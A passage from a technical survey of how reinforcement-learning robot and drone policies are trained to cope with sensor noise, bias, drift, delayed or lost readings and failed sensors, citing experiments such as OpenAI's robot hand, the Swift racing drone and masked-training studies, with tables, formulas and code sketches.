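The first term shrinks with n and the second grows. With σ at 10 millimetres and q at 1 millimetre, a plain average is most accurate after 17 readings, when its typical error is 3.5 millimetres. After 100 readings the error has risen to 5.9 millimetres. An estimator that gives the early readings more weight does better, but its error doesn't fall to zero either.

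To remove a bias or drift, the agent needs information that doesn't share the error, such as when a drone passes a gate whose position it knows or a peg touches the rim of a hole. A policy with memory can then estimate the offset and subtract it from later readings. Without such information, the policy can only tolerate the error, for example by leaving more clearance or relying on another sensor. Training with biased episodes rewards either solution, but training on step noise alone doesn't, so the resulting policy can perform badly under a constant offset. In *Assembling Two Parts in One Hand* (2026), large offsets made a noise-trained policy perform worse than one with no object tracking.

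Designers can also remove a bias before the policy sees it. *Simple Torque-Observation Alignment for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Grasping with a Direct-Drive Gripper* (2026) gives the policy the change in each motor's torque since the previous step:

yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = (xₜ − xₜ₋₁) + (εₜ − εₜ₋₁).

Taking the difference between consecutive torque readings cancels a constant bias and reduces a drift to its latest increment. However, it also doubles the variance of the per-step noise to 2σ², and the policy receives only the change in torque, not its level.

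### OpenAI's robot hand

The best-known use of two-part noise is in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018), in which OpenAI researchers trained a policy in simulation to turn a block in the palm of a five-fingered robot hand to a requested orientation. They then ran the policy on a physical hand and counted successive rotations until the block fell, 80 seconds passed without success, or the count reached 50.

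Each observation in training carried one error drawn at the start of the episode and another drawn at every step. The standard deviations were:

| Reading | Once per episode | Every step |
|---|---|---|
| Fingertip positions | 1 mm | 2 mm |
| Block position | 5 mm | 1 mm |
| Block orientation | 0.1 rad | 0.1 rad |

With these noise settings, averaging 16 readings of a still fingertip's position reduces the typical error from 2.2 to 1.1 millimetres. Averaging 16 readings of the block's position reduces it only from 5.1 to 5.0 millimetres, so the policy had to learn to handle the block despite errors in its observed position.

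The simulator also misplaced the motion-capture markers, by about 3 millimetres on the fingertips and 1 millimetre on the base of the hand, and recomputed the readings from those positions. Only the policy received these errors, because the team used a privileged critic. The team sometimes froze markers to imitate lost tracking. It left out the hand's own touch sensors because their readings depend on air pressure, temperature and the shape of the contact, and the team saw no practical way to simulate these effects.

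To measure the noise's effect, the team trained another policy with every randomization except observation noise. Each policy had ten trials on the physical hand, with the block's position either measured by motion capture or estimated by a network from three cameras.

| Block located by | Noise in training | Median | Mean and standard deviation | Rotations in each trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion capture | Yes | 13 | 18.8 ± 17.1 | 50, 41, 29, 27, 14, 12, 6, 4, 4, 1 |
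| Motion capture | No | 8.5 | 15.1 ± 14.5 | 45, 35, 23, 11, 9, 8, 7, 6, 6, 1 |
| Cameras | Yes | 11.5 | 15.2 ± 14.3 | 46, 28, 26, 15, 13, 10, 8, 3, 2, 1 |
| Cameras | No | 3.5 | 5.9 ± 6.6 | 20, 12, 11, 6, 5, 2, 2, 1, 0, 0 |

The medians fell from 13 to 8.5 with motion capture and from 11.5 to 3.5 with cameras. Each figure comes from ten trials of a single policy, and the spreads are about as large as the means. When every trial of the noise-trained policy is paired with every trial of the other policy, the noise-trained policy does better in 53.5 of 100 pairs with motion capture and 73.5 with cameras, counting ties as half. Equally good policies would average 50, so the motion-capture difference is small. With ten trials each, they would produce a gap as wide as the camera one, in either direction, about 8% of the time.

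The direction of the result still makes sense. The motion-capture system has a rated accuracy of about 0.02 millimetres, so the noise in training prepared the policy for errors that hardly occurred. The camera network was off by 9.3 millimetres on average. Andrychowicz and colleagues point out that this was more than the noise used in training, and that the policy still worked. If the 5-millimetre and 1-millimetre settings apply to each of three axes separately, though, the average distance between the true and reported positions in training was about 8 millimetres, so the excess may be smaller than it looks.

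Removing the randomized physics did far more harm than removing the noise. It cut the median with motion capture to 2.

### Roll-Drop

Someone had to choose every number in the hand's noise table, and a robot with more kinds of sensor needs a longer table. *Roll-Drop* (Campanaro, De Martini and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method with only one setting. It uses dropout, which switches off units in the neural network at random. (This is different from sensor dropout, the loss of readings.) Engineers normally apply dropout while adjusting a network's weights, so that no unit comes to depend too much on another. Roll-Drop applies it only while the policy is gathering experience in the simulator and turns it off while the weights are adjusted.

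Dropout leaves the observation exact. At each step, each of the 256 units in one layer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of switching off, so the policy loses a unit about once every 39 steps, or 0.8 seconds. The missing unit changes the action slightly, which takes the robot into a state it would not otherwise have visited and from which it has to recover. Training diverged when the dropout probability was 2.5 times as high.

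The paper's headline figure is an 80% success rate with up to 25% noise in the observations. It comes from a simulated four-legged robot walking over mildly rough ground. The test replaces each reading x with

x(1 + nu), where u is random between −1 and 1,

and 25% noise means n = 0.25. Each reading therefore ends up between 75% and 125% of its true value, with a typical error of 14%, and a joint that isn't moving still reports a speed of exactly zero. The errors average zero, so the test includes no bias or drift. The robot succeeds if it stays upright and covers at least one metre, at a commanded speed of half a metre a second. Campanaro and colleagues ran 100 trials at each noise level, with every policy trained from the same random seed. The other methods succeeded less than 40% of the time at the same noise level.

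Those other methods were plain training, training with random forces on the robot, and two versions of ordinary dropout. None of them trained with noisy observations, although the paper calls this the standard solution that Roll-Drop is meant to simplify. The experiment therefore shows that Roll-Drop is better than doing nothing about sensor noise, but not whether it can replace a noise model.

The test on a physical robot instead introduced a mismatch in the physics. The team trained policies with a motor stiffness of 20, then lowered it to 15 on the robot and commanded the robot to stand still. The Roll-Drop policy kept its balance, but the policy trained without Roll-Drop could not stand.

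### Noise models fitted to recordings

A designer with access to the real machine can record its sensor errors and reproduce them. The leading example is Swift, a racing drone that won 15 of its 25 races against three human champions. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, describe how they trained it. Swift estimates its position, velocity and orientation from a camera and an inertial sensor, and at racing speed motion blur makes these estimates drift badly. The team handled this in five steps:

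1. They trained a policy in a simulator with exact readings, for 100 million steps.
2. They flew the real drone around the track, controlled with positions from a motion-capture system, and recorded what the onboard sensors reported at the same time. Three runs gave about 50 seconds of data.
3. They subtracted the motion-capture values from the onboard estimates to get the error at every moment.
4. They fitted a Gaussian process to each of nine components of the error, as a function of the drone's true state.
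5. They drew random error patterns from the fitted model, added them to the simulator's observations and trained the policy for another 20 million steps.

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole functions, here functions from the drone's state to its sensor error. A formula called the kernel sets how similar the errors in two states z and z′ should be. Its main term is

σ_f² exp(−½ (z − z′)ᵀ L⁻² (z − z′)),

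where σ_f sets the size of the errors and L holds a length scale for each component of the state. The smooth part of the error has a correlation of 0.61 between two states one length scale apart, and of only 0.01 at three. An error pattern drawn from this model changes gradually as the drone flies and depends on where the drone is and how it is moving. It can thus reproduce a lasting offset, a slow drift and a rise in error through a sharp turn, without the designer having to write a formula for each.

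A model fitted on 50 seconds of flight may miss some of the errors the new policy meets, because that policy will fly differently and visit other states. The team checked this by repeating the recording and fitting with the improved policy. A further round of training changed the lap time by only 0.02 seconds. However, the model is specific to one track and one set of sensors, and the system can fail if the surroundings look different from those in the recordings.

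In simulated tests with errors drawn from the fitted model, Swift completed its laps, while a policy trained with ordinary domain randomization of both physics and observations could not finish one. Kaufmann and colleagues admit that the comparison is not entirely fair, since Swift had trained on the model that generated the test errors. When they gave the competing methods the same error model, all of them completed more of the track, but only Swift finished it reliably.

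Other projects fit less of their noise model to data and need less equipment. The torque-sensing gripper's designers ran each type of motor on a test bench and used the leftover error of their calibration as the standard deviation of its step noise. They measured the size of the noise but assumed that it is Gaussian and independent between steps. *Safe Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation via Combined Model and Learning-based Control* (Schperberg, Wang and Di Cairano, 2026) takes the noise for a four-legged robot with an arm from the robot's own Kalman filter. The filter outputs a covariance matrix Pₜ, which gives the expected size of its errors at step t and how they vary together. The simulator adds a draw from N(0, Pₜ) to the true velocity, so the noise grows with the filter's estimated uncertainty. But the draws are independent between steps, whereas a real filter's error will probably still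 be in the same direction 20 milliseconds later. A policy trained in the simulator could therefore learn to average away errors that would persist on the robot.

### Which kind transfers better

Hand-set step noise is still common. *Agile Fall Recovery for Quadrotors with Bidirectional Thrust via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, adds Gaussian noise with a setting of 0.2 radians per second to the drone's turning rate and 0.5 metres per second squared to its acceleration. Some tasks need no added noise. The *E2E-Fly* drones flew in the real world after training without noise on their position and motion readings, although tasks that relied on a camera needed simulated noise.

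The largest measured difference comes from the depth-camera work of Sun and colleagues, who trained humanoid robots to cross stairs, gaps and platforms. Their full camera model has eight operators. Besides distance-dependent noise, it includes holes where a stereo camera cannot match its two images, smooth patches of interference, lens distortion and calibration errors.

| Camera faults in training | Success in the test |
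|---|---|
| Step noise with σ = 0.01, and 0.1% of pixels missing | 43.0% |
| Distance-dependent noise and image preprocessing only | 58.0% |
| Hole filling and random masking | 62.0% |
| Full camera model | 98.9% |

These figures come from a simulator. The team made its depth images look real using a separate network trained on real and simulated images. None of the policies had trained on that network's output. On a real humanoid, the policy with the full camera model succeeded in 88 of 90 trials, but the team reports no real-world trials for the policy with plain noise.

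Removing one operator at a time suggests which faults matter. Success drops to 90.4% without the stereo holes, 92.1% without distance-dependent noise, 94.5% without calibration errors, 96.2% without the smooth interference and 96.9% without lens distortion. Of these five, the version in the table's second row keeps only distance-dependent noise. The separate losses from removing the other four add up to 17.6 points, but that version scores 40.9 points below the full model. Either the faults do much more damage in combination, or the policies differed in more than their noise.

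Sun and colleagues chose the ranges of their operators by hand, so their result is evidence for giving noise the right structure but provides little evidence on whether to fit its size to data.

In *From Festival Video to the Stage*, Shehata (2026) trained a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints, to perform a 43-second Japanese festival dance. The robot estimates its position by adding up its movements, and the estimate drifts. A policy trained with ordinary step noise relied on that estimate and moved sideways to correct for the error until the robot fell. Shehata then trained the same policy further with an error model that included lasting offsets and drift. Its reward in simulation fell from 40.3 to 35.4, and it strayed half a metre or more from the planned position because it had learned to rely less on its position estimate. On the real floor, it performed better and was the first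 policy to keep dancing for a sustained period without a safety rope.

This result comes from one robot, one dance and one pair of policies. Shehata also found that his software had been writing wrong motor settings, without warning, into some of the files he loaded onto the robot. The files he checked and repaired start with the version that introduced the drift, so the comparison is valid only if the earlier version's file had the right settings. Still, the result fits what averaging does to each kind of error. Step noise averages out, so a policy can rely on a position estimate over time, whereas drift makes the estimate less reliable with every step.

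Simulated rewards can be misleading here. *Robust Reinforcement Learning-Based Locomotion for Resource-Constrained Quadrupeds with Exteroceptive Sensing* (2025) reports that removing a bias from a walking robot's readings of ground height, while keeping the step noise, barely changed the learning curve. Shehata's two policies also differed modestly in simulated reward, with the worse policy scoring higher.

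There is also evidence against adding noise. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites an earlier experiment by Glossop and colleagues in which policies trained with observation noise did worse than policies trained without it at every noise level tested. That cannot happen in the target task, where training always finds the best rule for the noise used in training. A neural network searches for its rule by trial and error, and noise makes the search harder.

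*Knowledge-Guided Hierarchical Policy Learning for High-Precision Cylindrical Assembly under Tight Tolerances* (2026) trained a simulated robot to fit cylindrical parts together, with and without Gaussian noise on all its readings. Noise with σ = 0.02 mostly delayed learning. It cut the success rate from 69.8% to 38.5% in the first 400 training episodes, but in the last 400 of 2,000 episodes the rate was 97.4% with noise and 98.7% without it. Stopping after 400 episodes would therefore have overstated the lasting effect of this noise. With more noise, the robot reached only 62.0% at σ = 0.1 and 32.8% at σ = 0.2.

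## Stale and delayed data

A stale observation is an old reading presented as current. Unlike a reading corrupted by noise, bias or drift, it was correct when the sensor took it, but the world has since changed. For a fixed delay of n steps, *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (Alves Neto, 2026) gives the formula oₜ = sₜ₋ₙ, where s is the true state and o is the observation.

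The error depends on how much has changed since the measurement. With a delay of half a second, the reported position of a parked car is still exact, but a car travelling at 20 metres per second is reported 10 metres behind its true position. Averaging several readings helps against noise that varies from step to step, but it makes this error larger because it mixes in even older positions.

### One buffer for several faults

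A simulator can produce all the common forms of staleness with a list of readings that are still on their way to the agent:

```
inbox, held, held_time = [], first_reading, 0

def deliver(t, reading):
    if random() >= loss_prob:                     # lost packets never enter
        inbox.append((t + draw_delay(), t, reading))
    for message in sorted(inbox):
        arrival, taken, value = message
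        if arrival <= t:
            inbox.remove(message)
            if taken > held_time or not discard_old:
                held, held_time = value, taken
    return held                                   # what the policy receives
```

If `draw_delay` always returns 2, every reading arrives two steps late. If it returns a random number, some readings arrive out of order, and `discard_old` determines whether an older reading that arrives late replaces a newer one. Setting `loss_prob` to 1 for a few steps freezes the observation, because the policy keeps receiving the last value that got through.

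The table shows the age, in steps, of the reading the policy receives. In the two random cases, the readings from steps 1 to 7 take 1, 3, 1, 2, 2, 1 and 1 steps to arrive.

| Fault | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 | Step 7 | Step 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed delay of 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Frozen during steps 5 to 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Random delay, old readings discarded | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
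| Random delay, old readings accepted | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The last two rows differ only at step 5, when the reading from step 2 arrives after the one from step 3. If the simulator accepts the late reading, a car driving steadily forward appears to jump back, and a policy that estimates velocity from successive positions gets the wrong sign.

A lost packet produces a stale reading when the receiver fills the gap with the last value. (If the receiver marks the gap instead, the reading is missing rather than stale.) If the network loses each packet independently with probability p and the receiver fills every gap, the policy's reading is at least k steps old with probability pᵏ, and its average age is p/(1 − p). A loss rate of 10% adds only 0.11 steps on average, although real losses often come in bursts. The receiver can use a time stamp on each message to tell how old a reading is after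 a lost packet, but not to detect a frozen sensor that keeps sending its old value with a new time.

### A car that steers by an old position

Suppose a car has been driving steadily 1 metre to the right of the centre of its lane. At each step, the controller moves it towards the centre by half the offset it reads. With current readings, the offset halves each time. With readings three steps old, the offset follows xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − 0.5xₜ₋₃, where xₜ is the offset at step t.

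| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset with current readings (m) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Offset with readings 3 steps old (m) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | −0.50 | −1.00 | −1.25 | −1.25 | 1.50 |

The car reaches the centre at step 2, but the controller still reads 1 metre and keeps steering left. By step 12 the car is further to the right than when it started, and the swings keep growing. With this delay, they grow whenever the controller corrects more than about 44% of the reading. It avoids overshooting only if it corrects no more than about a tenth. A policy without memory can learn this gentler correction by training with the delay, but the car then takes much longer to return to the centre.

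A controller that remembers its own actions can do better. At step 3 it reads 1 metre, but it has moved the car by −0.5, −0.25 and −0.125 metres since that measurement was taken. Adding these moves to the reading gives the true offset, 0.125 metres, so the controller can steer exactly as it would without a delay.

### How recent actions remove a fixed delay

The same idea works for any fixed delay. Instead of the old state alone, the policy receives

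xₜ = (sₜ₋ₙ, aₜ₋ₙ, …, aₜ₋₁),

the latest state to arrive and every action since. One step later, the state in the list becomes sₜ₋ₙ₊₁, which depends only on sₜ₋ₙ and aₜ₋ₙ. Both were already in the list. The oldest action drops out and the newest one joins at the end. The list therefore contains everything from the past that helps predict its own next value, and the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process again. A standard algorithm can solve it, with the expected reward given the list in place of the reward for a known state. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays*, trace this result to papers from 1992 and 2003. They also point out that the time to sense, to compute an action and to carry it out can all count towards the same total delay.

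Treating the last observed state and the actions taken since then as a single state makes the problem larger. With 20 states and 5 actions, a delay of 4 steps gives 20 × 5⁴ = 12,500 possible combinations, and a delay of 10 gives about 195 million. Computing the best policy exactly is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case.

Learning how the environment behaves is much easier, according to Chen, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Impaired Observability*. They study the regret, which is the total reward a learner gives up over K episodes compared with the best policy under the same delay. For S states, A actions, episodes of H steps and delays shorter than D steps, with D at most H, the main term of their upper bound grows as

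D²√(DH³SAK),

apart from logarithms. The number of actions enters as A and not as a power that grows with the delay, because the algorithm only has to learn ordinary one-step transitions and the distribution of delays. All late readings reach it by the end of the episode. Doubling D multiplies this bound by about 5.7. They also prove that for some problems the regret must grow at least in proportion to √D, so the true effect of the delay lies somewhere between.

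When a reading never arrives, its information is permanently lost. For this case, Chen and colleagues prove a bound that grows as S√(H³AK). If only a small share λ of the readings arrives, the bound is also proportional to 1/λ², because the learner needs two consecutive readings to observe a transition. When the loss rate is below 1/A, they prove a bound that depends on √S instead of S once K is large. These results assume that the agent knows which readings are missing.

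Regret doesn't measure the performance lost to the delay itself, because the comparison policy also acts on delayed observations. This loss is zero in a deterministic environment, such as the lane example, but random disturbances make the current state harder to estimate from old readings. If gusts of wind push the car sideways by an unpredictable amount with standard deviation q at each step, the best estimate of its position from a reading three steps old has an error with standard deviation q√3.

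One extra step of delay can also sharply reduce the reward an agent can expect. Chen and colleagues construct a two-state task in which the state stays the same until the only rewarded step, where the agent earns the reward if its action matches the state. With a delay of n steps, the first observation arrives just in time for the agent to use it. If the delay is n + 1, the agent has to guess and loses half the expected reward.

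### Why random delay is harder

Giving the agent its recent actions is enough only if it also knows which of them the reading already reflects. In the lane example, the controller read 1 metre after moves of −0.5, −0.25 and −0.125 metres. If the reading is three steps old, it includes none of these moves, and the car is at 0.125 metres. If it is one step old, it lacks only the last move, and the car is at 0.875 metres. A policy that isn't given the reading's age can't tell these cases apart without earlier readings.

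Designers often randomize the delay during training. *Sim2Real Transfer for Deep Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic State Transition Delays*, by Sandha, Garcia and colleagues, describes earlier projects that did this. Some, including the robot-hand project, drew a new delay at every step, and another drew one delay per episode. The paper also cites an experiment by Peng and colleagues in which removing random delays from training cut a robot arm's real-world success rate from 89% to 29%.

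Sandha and colleagues argue that randomization wastes information, because a robot can measure how long its own computer takes. Training for a range of values makes more sense for something like floor friction, which a robot can't easily measure. Their test vehicle, a one-eighteenth-scale car, takes 15 to 20 milliseconds to run its policy on the graphics processor and up to 34 on the main processor. Its camera nominally runs at 30 frames per second but delivers images 20 to 45 milliseconds apart.

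Researchers trained two sets of policies in a simulator with computing delays between 10 and 120 milliseconds. Both sets trained with the same variation in timing, but one also received the current computing delay and the interval between images as inputs. Three policies from each set then drove a real car around a 7.3-metre track, with delay deliberately added.

| Delay on the real car | Laps completed, timing as input | Laps completed, random delay only |
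|---|---|---|
| 20 ms | 20 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| 60 ms | 17 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| 100 ms | 13 of 24 | 7 of 24 |

At the two longer delays combined, the policies with timing inputs completed 30 of 48 laps, compared with 18 of 48 for those without. Only three networks of each type were tested, so this is weaker evidence than 96 independent trials would be. Differences in speed may explain the result. In the simulator, the policies with timing inputs slowed from 1.50 to 1.40 metres per second as the delay rose from 20 to 100 milliseconds, while the others stayed at about 1.45.

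Memory could in principle replace the timing inputs, because a policy can infer the delay from how the robot responds. Sandha and colleagues tested this on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The best average training reward was 857 with random delays alone, 974 with memory added, 1,199 with timing inputs added instead, and 1,278 with both. The memory networks needed about four times as many training iterations. Randomization alone wasn't enough, but it helped a great deal, since policies trained without variation in timing failed at a delay of just over 8 milliseconds.

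### Time stamps and the newest reading

The runner and the car needed only two extra numbers because their delays were at most about as long as the interval between observations. For longer random delays, *Reinforcement Learning with Random Delays* (Ramstedt, Bouteiller and colleagues, 2020) gives the policy the latest observation, the delay of that observation, the last K actions, and the delay of the action being carried out. K is the longest total delay the designer allows for.

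Each message carries a time stamp, and the receiver discards any message older than one it already has. If nothing new arrives, the policy receives the last observation again with its age increased by one. To let the agent measure the total delay without synchronized clocks, the robot attaches to each observation the time stamp of the action it was carrying out when it took the observation. The agent looks up that action in its list. The robot also sends a running total of its rewards, so discarding a message doesn't lose any reward.

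The paper's algorithm, delay-correcting actor-critic (DCAC), extends soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method that learns from stored experience. This creates a difficulty because the stored lists of recent actions come from older versions of the policy. However, with a total delay of five steps, a new action can't affect the next five observations. DCAC therefore replaces the stored actions over that stretch with ones the current policy would choose, and the recorded observations and rewards remain valid. In the paper's example, a record from a policy that always goes left becomes a valid record for one that always goes right. DCAC can then count several steps of real reward before relying on an estimate of the rest.

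Ramstedt and colleagues tested this with delays recorded over Wi-Fi between a computer and a flying robot. Most delays were below 60 milliseconds, but some reached one second. Because newer messages nearly always arrived before the slow ones, the team could cap the delay at 80 milliseconds, or four steps, without a visible loss. Over six runs per task, DCAC learned better than SAC given the same extra inputs, although no method succeeded on the four-legged Ant task under these delays. In a separate test, SAC without the action list scored close to random behaviour even with a constant delay of one step.

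### Waiting for the worst case

Lee and colleagues turn random delays into a fixed one. Their conservative agent holds every reading until it is as old as the longest possible delay, then uses the readings in the order the sensor took them. If delays range from 1 to 5 steps, a reading that arrives after 2 steps waits for another 3. The delay is then always 5 steps, so any method for fixed delays applies.

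They combined this buffer with a method in which the policy sees the full list of actions but the privileged critic sees only the ordinary state, so the critic doesn't have to learn from the larger input. They tested it on six simulated control tasks, with delays drawn uniformly between 1 and a maximum, using five training runs of a million steps each. In the table, 0 is the score of random actions and 1 is the score of SAC without a delay.

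| Method | Maximum delay 5 | Maximum delay 10 | Maximum delay 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative agent | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.48 |
| Predicting the present state with a learned model | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| DCAC | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.03 |

The averages don't show how much results differ between tasks. On the pendulum-balancing task with a maximum delay of 20 steps, the conservative agent scored 0.58 and the prediction method 0.97. The length of a step also differs between robots, so 20 steps last one second for Ant but only 0.16 seconds for the one-legged Hopper.

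The conservative agent scored about the same under random delays as under a constant delay equal to the maximum, as expected. The paper assumes that an agent may use a reading only after it has used every earlier one. Under this rule, waiting loses almost nothing, because once one reading has taken the full 20 steps, every later one is also 20 steps old by the time an ordinary agent uses it. If the agent may instead skip to the newest reading, as in the Wi-Fi experiment, delays drawn uniformly from 1 to 20 steps give it readings about 5.3 steps old on average, so waiting loses much more. We can't tell from the scores which approach is better, because the methods in the table also learn in different ways.

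Rare long delays are a more serious problem for waiting. To cover the one-second outliers in the Wi-Fi recordings, the buffer would have to hold every reading for 50 steps. Lee and colleagues suggest setting a cut-off at a high percentile of the delays and repeating the last reading when a new one takes longer than that. This requires knowing the distribution of delays in advance, and it brings back some of the variation in staleness that the buffer had removed.

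### Training with a simulated network

*CALF* (Purves and Liò, 2026) tested policies over a real network, with the simulated task running on a Raspberry Pi and the policy on a desktop computer. It compared policies trained with no delay, with a fixed delay of 50 milliseconds, and with a network model that had an average delay of 30 milliseconds, random variation of 10 milliseconds and a 2% chance of losing each message. The hardest test used a Wi-Fi connection degraded to an average delay of 80 milliseconds, variation of 40 milliseconds and 10% message loss.

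One task was to balance a pole on a cart for one point per step, up to 500. All the policies received several recent observations, and the scores are averages over ten training runs.

| Training | No network | Ethernet | Normal Wi-Fi | Degraded Wi-Fi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 495 | 288 | 173 | 92 |
| Fixed delay | 482 | 425 | 348 | 218 |
| Full network model | 476 | 458 | 442 | 378 |

In the second task, an agent had to find a key and open a door in a grid. On degraded Wi-Fi, it succeeded 44% of the time after training with no delay, 64% with the fixed delay and 74% with the full model. Without a network, the order was reversed, with success rates of 94%, 91% and 89%. In both tasks, then, training with delays slightly reduced performance when no network was involved.

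The Ethernet scores are hard to explain by delay alone. The round trip took about 9 milliseconds, less than half a control step at the 50 steps per second that Purves and Liò mention, yet the clean-trained policy lost over 200 points. Running the task across two machines may have changed something else.

Purves and Liò conclude that variation and loss do more harm than a constant delay. They trained policies on one network fault at a time and ran them on the degraded connection. The policies scored 275 after training with a constant 50-millisecond delay, 315 with random delay and 308 with 10% loss. These gaps are smaller than the spread between training runs, which was about 50 points. The constant-delay policy also scored 218 in the main comparison, although the paper describes its training the same way. The full model's advantage, with a score of 378, is clearer than the ranking of the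 separate faults. None of the policies received the measured delay, so the experiment doesn't show whether time stamps would have helped.

### Frozen markers on the robot hand

Unlike in the network experiments, the delay on the robot hand depended on what the agent was doing. Besides freezing simulated markers at random, Andrychowicz and colleagues froze any marker that came close to another marker or to the block. A fingertip's position is therefore most likely to be stale when the finger is near the block and needs to move accurately. The policy chose about 12 actions a second, so a marker frozen for three actions was about a quarter of a second out of date.

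The researchers grouped this freezing with other "unmodeled effects": slack in the motors, delayed and noisy actions, and small random forces on the block. A policy trained without any of these effects achieved a median of 2 rotations on the physical hand, compared with 13 for the full training. This drop is much larger than the one from removing observation noise, but it can't be attributed to stale readings because any of the other effects removed with them could account for much of it.

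## Missing readings and failed sensors

When a reading is missing, the simulator has to substitute a value, because most neural networks expect the same number of inputs at every step. The missing data can be a single number or a camera's entire output, and the gap can last one step or the rest of the episode. Designers simulate each case with a different mask.

| What is lost | Typical cause | Mask in training |
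|---|---|---|
| One reading, briefly | A glitch in one sensor | A separate draw for each reading at every step |
| A whole frame | A lost network packet | One draw per step, covering all readings |
| One sensor, for good | A broken cable | One draw per episode, held to the end |
| A whole modality, such as vision | A camera failure | One draw covering everything that modality supplies |

These losses leave the policy with different information. After one lost reading, the policy can still estimate the value well from the previous reading and the other sensors. When a whole frame is lost, no sensor provides a current reading, so the policy needs memory. When a sensor fails permanently, memory stops helping because the last reading gets older at every step, and the policy has to estimate the value from the remaining sensors. If the robot loses its cameras, the remaining sensors may not provide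 the missing information at all, since joint angles don't show where a cube is.

Training on one pattern of missing readings prepares a policy poorly for another. If the simulator hides each reading independently with probability 0.3 at every step, a given sensor will lose all its readings over a given ten-step stretch only about six times in a million. A policy trained this way learns to handle short gaps but almost never encounters a failed sensor.

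### A zero and a missing value

A policy can't tell a zero used as filler from a live reading of zero unless it also receives a flag, an extra input of 0 or 1 that marks whether the reading is live.

A variant of the target task shows how much the flag helps. Suppose the target is at 0 or 2 with equal probability. The sensor is exact when it works, but it fails in half of the trials and then returns 0. The three agents below all answer 2 when they read 2 and differ only when they read 0.

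| Agent | Answer to a live 0 | Answer to a missing reading | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without failures | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Trained with failures, no flag | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Trained with failures and a flag | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Without the flag, a reading of 0 leaves a 1/3 probability that the target is at 2, so the agent hedges even when the sensor works. The flag lets the agent rely on a 0 from a working sensor and use the average position only when it has no reading.

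A flag can also lead a policy to neglect a useful sensor. Rasool, Pack and Ahmed (2026), in *Why Does Sensor Depth Fail Learned Manipulation Policies?*, studied the holes in depth-camera images. Their simulated robot arm learned to pick up a cube by imitating demonstrations rather than by reinforcement learning. It received colour images, a depth image, and a validity mask that flagged every missing pixel. They trained eight policies for each of three image encoders.

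With realistic noise but no holes (missing depth readings), adding depth to colour raised the success rate by about 10 points. With holes in about 16% of the wrist camera's image, as on the real camera, adding depth changed the success rate by −1.3, +1.8 and +0.3 points. The policies trained with holes had largely stopped using depth. Blanking the depth input cost them only 3 to 18 points, compared with 35 to 52 points for policies trained without holes. Filling each hole from the nearest valid pixel and marking it as valid restored most of the benefit of depth.

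The false flag probably worked better because the filled-in values were nearly right. Neighbouring pixels usually show similar distances, whereas a zero in place of a joint angle is only a guess. Some policies trained on complete depth images did worse than colour-only policies when holes appeared in use, so leaving the holes out of training did not solve the problem.

### Masked training, step by step

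Skand, Pandit and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Masked Training Strategies Yield Control Policies That Are Robust*, used reinforcement learning to train policies that work with many different subsets of their sensors. They assume that a separate system has already detected the failure, so the policy always receives correct flags. For M sensors, the training code draws a mask in two stages:

```
def draw_mask(M, p):
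    present = [1] * M
    size    = randint(1, M - 1)            # how many sensors are at risk
    for k in sample(range(M), size):       # which ones
        if random() < p:
            present[k] = 0                 # sensor k is missing
    return present
```

At least one sensor always keeps working. If every subset size is equally likely, each sensor is missing in a fraction p/2 of draws. With four sensors and p = 0.5, each is missing a quarter of the time, and about 29% of draws leave all four working, so the policy still trains on some complete observations.

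For sensors on the robot's body, the policy receives a list of readings, with zeros for missing values, followed by one flag per sensor. Each camera image goes through its own network, which turns it into a list of 512 numbers. A transformer, a type of network that accepts a varying number of inputs, then combines the lists. The code masks a camera by leaving out its list, so a missing camera needs no filler or flag. Skand and colleagues also tried giving the transformer each body sensor as a separate input, but training became unstable. On one walking task, only one run in five succeeded with the largest version of the transformer, and none succeeded with two smaller versions.

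In simulation, Walker, a two-legged figure, had seven sensors that could fail, and Cassie, a two-legged robot, had four. In five simulated tasks with a robot arm, such as stacking cubes or opening a drawer, the policy received a colour image and a depth image from each of two viewpoints.

For the walking tasks, the researchers compared masked training with two ways of filling in missing readings for an ordinary policy. One substitutes zero, and the other, imputation, uses a second network to predict the missing value from the previous ten states. With zeros, Walker's score depended heavily on which sensor had failed, and its score under the worst failure was between a twentieth and a fifth of its score under the mildest. Imputation narrowed this range, but masked training still scored higher on average. On Cassie, the imputed values were accurate for the first 5 to 10 steps and much worse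 by steps 15 to 20, and the robot fell after about 250 steps. The researchers suspect that small errors pushed the robot into postures the second network had rarely seen, which made its next predictions worse. Extending the network's history to 50 steps made little difference.

Removing one of the four image streams from the robot-arm tasks gave these success rates, averaged over the streams and three training runs:

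| Task | Ordinary policy, nothing missing | Reconstructing missing images | Same transformer, no masks in training | Masked training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cube | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.86 |
| Pick up household objects | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.79 |
| Stack cubes | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.82 |
| Open a drawer | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.79 |
| Open a door | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.28 | 0.77 |

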